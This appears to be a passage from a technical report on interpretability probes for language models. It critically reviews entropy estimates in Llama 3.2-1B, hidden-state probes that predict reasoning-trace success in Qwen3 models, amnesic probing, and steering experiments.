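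*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated the entropy of hidden states at different positions in Llama 3.2-1B. The estimate rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, which the paper interprets as a fixed bandwidth for each layer. If different prompts always produce different hidden states, the true entropy of those states equals that of the preceding text and keeps rising as the text gets longer. In that case, the plateau must come from the estimate or from the limited precision of the states.

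| Measure | What it estimates | Involves X or Y? | Probe measure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens that a decoder recovers | How well a trained decoder can reconstruct the prompt | X | Yes |
| Soft-binned information | How strongly a state's direction depends on nearby tokens | Both, as short runs of tokens | No |
| Matrix-based entropy | How evenly states spread over directions | Neither | No |
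| Entropy of hidden states by position | How varied the states are | Neither | No |

### A sufficiency condition for reasoning traces

Some models write out a long chain of reasoning, called a trace, before they answer. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a trace would end in the right answer. They studied Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard maths problems. Here X is the problem and the reasoning so far, Y is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and T consists of hidden states from two layers at one position in each step.

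A probe trained with log loss on final answers learns the probability of success given T. Subhnil and colleagues prove that this equals the probability of success given X only if T determines the probability given X. They call this condition representation sufficiency, and it is the same requirement that Sevetlidis derives for log loss. Subhnil and colleagues do not test this condition. They check that the probe is well calibrated but, as in Sevetlidis's example, a predictor can be perfectly calibrated even when T has lost information about Y.

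The injectivity theorem suggests that the exact condition is easy to meet if the last state comes from the end of the reasoning so far, because that state identifies the whole text. In this experiment, a padding error shifted the readings by up to 512 tokens, so the state often came from an earlier position. For about half the traces, the reading for the final step came from a previous step. T was then computed without the latest tokens, so even exact sufficiency could fail.

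Subhnil and colleagues estimated the success rate at a given point by running the model 8 or 16 times from there. They then sorted wrong traces into three groups by these rates. In a capability gap, the model had almost no chance of success from the start. In a near miss, it kept a reasonable chance throughout. In the remaining traces, a particular step, called the fatal step here, ended the chance of recovery. The dividing line was a success rate of 10%, which with eight runs means no successes. A point with a true success rate of 25% would fail eight independent runs about 10% of the time (0.75⁸), so the labels are quite noisy.

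The probe trained on final answers distinguished right from wrong traces with an AUROC of 0.81 at both model sizes. A classifier that used only simple text features, such as sentence length and signs of backtracking, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The hidden states therefore improved slightly on these features, but by less than the 0.05 margin that Subhnil and colleagues had set in advance.

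In the larger model, the probe predicted at least a 50% chance of success for 81% of the wrong traces with a fatal step and 47% of the near misses. A second probe, trained on success rates for the wrong traces, ranked the two groups in the opposite order. The first probe scored a random fatal-step trace above a random near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. Both used the same hidden states, so T supports either ranking. The change of target probably explains much of the reversal, because near misses by definition have higher success rates near the end. But no experiment isolated the effect of the target from the other differences between the probes. The second probe could also use later steps when it scored a step, and it was trained with different step weights and on a different schedule.

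Finding the fatal step was harder. Since fatal steps tend to come late, a simple rule placed the step at a fixed fraction of the trace. In the smaller model, a probe trained to locate the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. In the larger model, the rule came within two steps of the fatal step 50% of the time, while two versions of another probe did so 43% and 40% of the time. The errors in the reading positions and the noisy labels could both have lowered the probes' scores, so the hidden states may still contain the location.

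Subhnil and colleagues also conclude that training on success rates did not produce accurate estimates for individual steps, because always predicting zero gave a smaller average absolute error. That comparison is unfair, because a probe trained with log loss should predict the mean, while the median minimizes absolute error. Suppose the probe cannot distinguish between a group of steps, and the success rate is 0 for 80% of them and 0.5 for the rest. The probe should predict the mean, 0.1, which has an average absolute error of 0.16, while predicting the median, zero, has an error of only 0.10. Log loss would have been a fairer way to score the estimates.

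### Information that is present and information that is used

A successful probe shows that a property is decodable, but the model may never use it. For example, Pimentel and colleagues decoded grammatical trees from BERT that did not closely match the weights of any single attention head, although several heads together might use them. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding by Ravichander and colleagues that models encode linguistic properties even when their task does not require them. By this report's measures, those models fail a minimality test for a named variable.

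Amnesic probing tests use by removing a property and observing what changes:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from T.
2. Remove the direction that the classifier relies on. If its weights are w, each state t becomes t − (w·t/‖w‖²)w.
3. Train a new classifier on the altered states, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than chance.
4. Pass the altered states to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.
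5. Compare the change with the effect of removing the same number of random directions, since any removal can do some damage.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to BERT's word predictions and found that a high probe score did not mean the model used the property.

The 2-bit example shows how a probe and a removal test can differ. The task is to report A, and B is an independent bit. If T = (A, B) and the next layer copies the first entry, a probe decodes B perfectly even though the next layer doesn't use it, so setting the second entry to zero does not change the output. Removing A instead reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%.

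The same task also shows the limits of removal. If T = (A xor B, B), no linear classifier can predict A, so the procedure removes nothing, even though a nonlinear next layer recovers A and depends on it. Setting the second entry to zero, which removes B, also cuts accuracy to 50%, because the next layer needs both entries to compute A. An effect on behaviour therefore shows that the model uses the removed direction, but not that the task requires the property.

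Newer tests often use steering, which adds a direction to the hidden states instead of removing one. Subhnil and colleagues describe two examples from 2026. Yuan and colleagues could decode whether answers were correct in all the models they tested, but steering two of them along the probe's direction did not consistently raise accuracy. The probe may have found a signal that correlates with correctness but does not influence the answer.

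Nadaf found the opposite pattern in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had to infer a task from examples in the prompt. The experiment added function vectors, which are directions that represent a task, to the hidden states. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, these vectors steered the output even though three decoders, including a two-layer probe, could not decode the answer from the hidden states. A low probe score therefore does not rule out that the model uses information the probe cannot extract.
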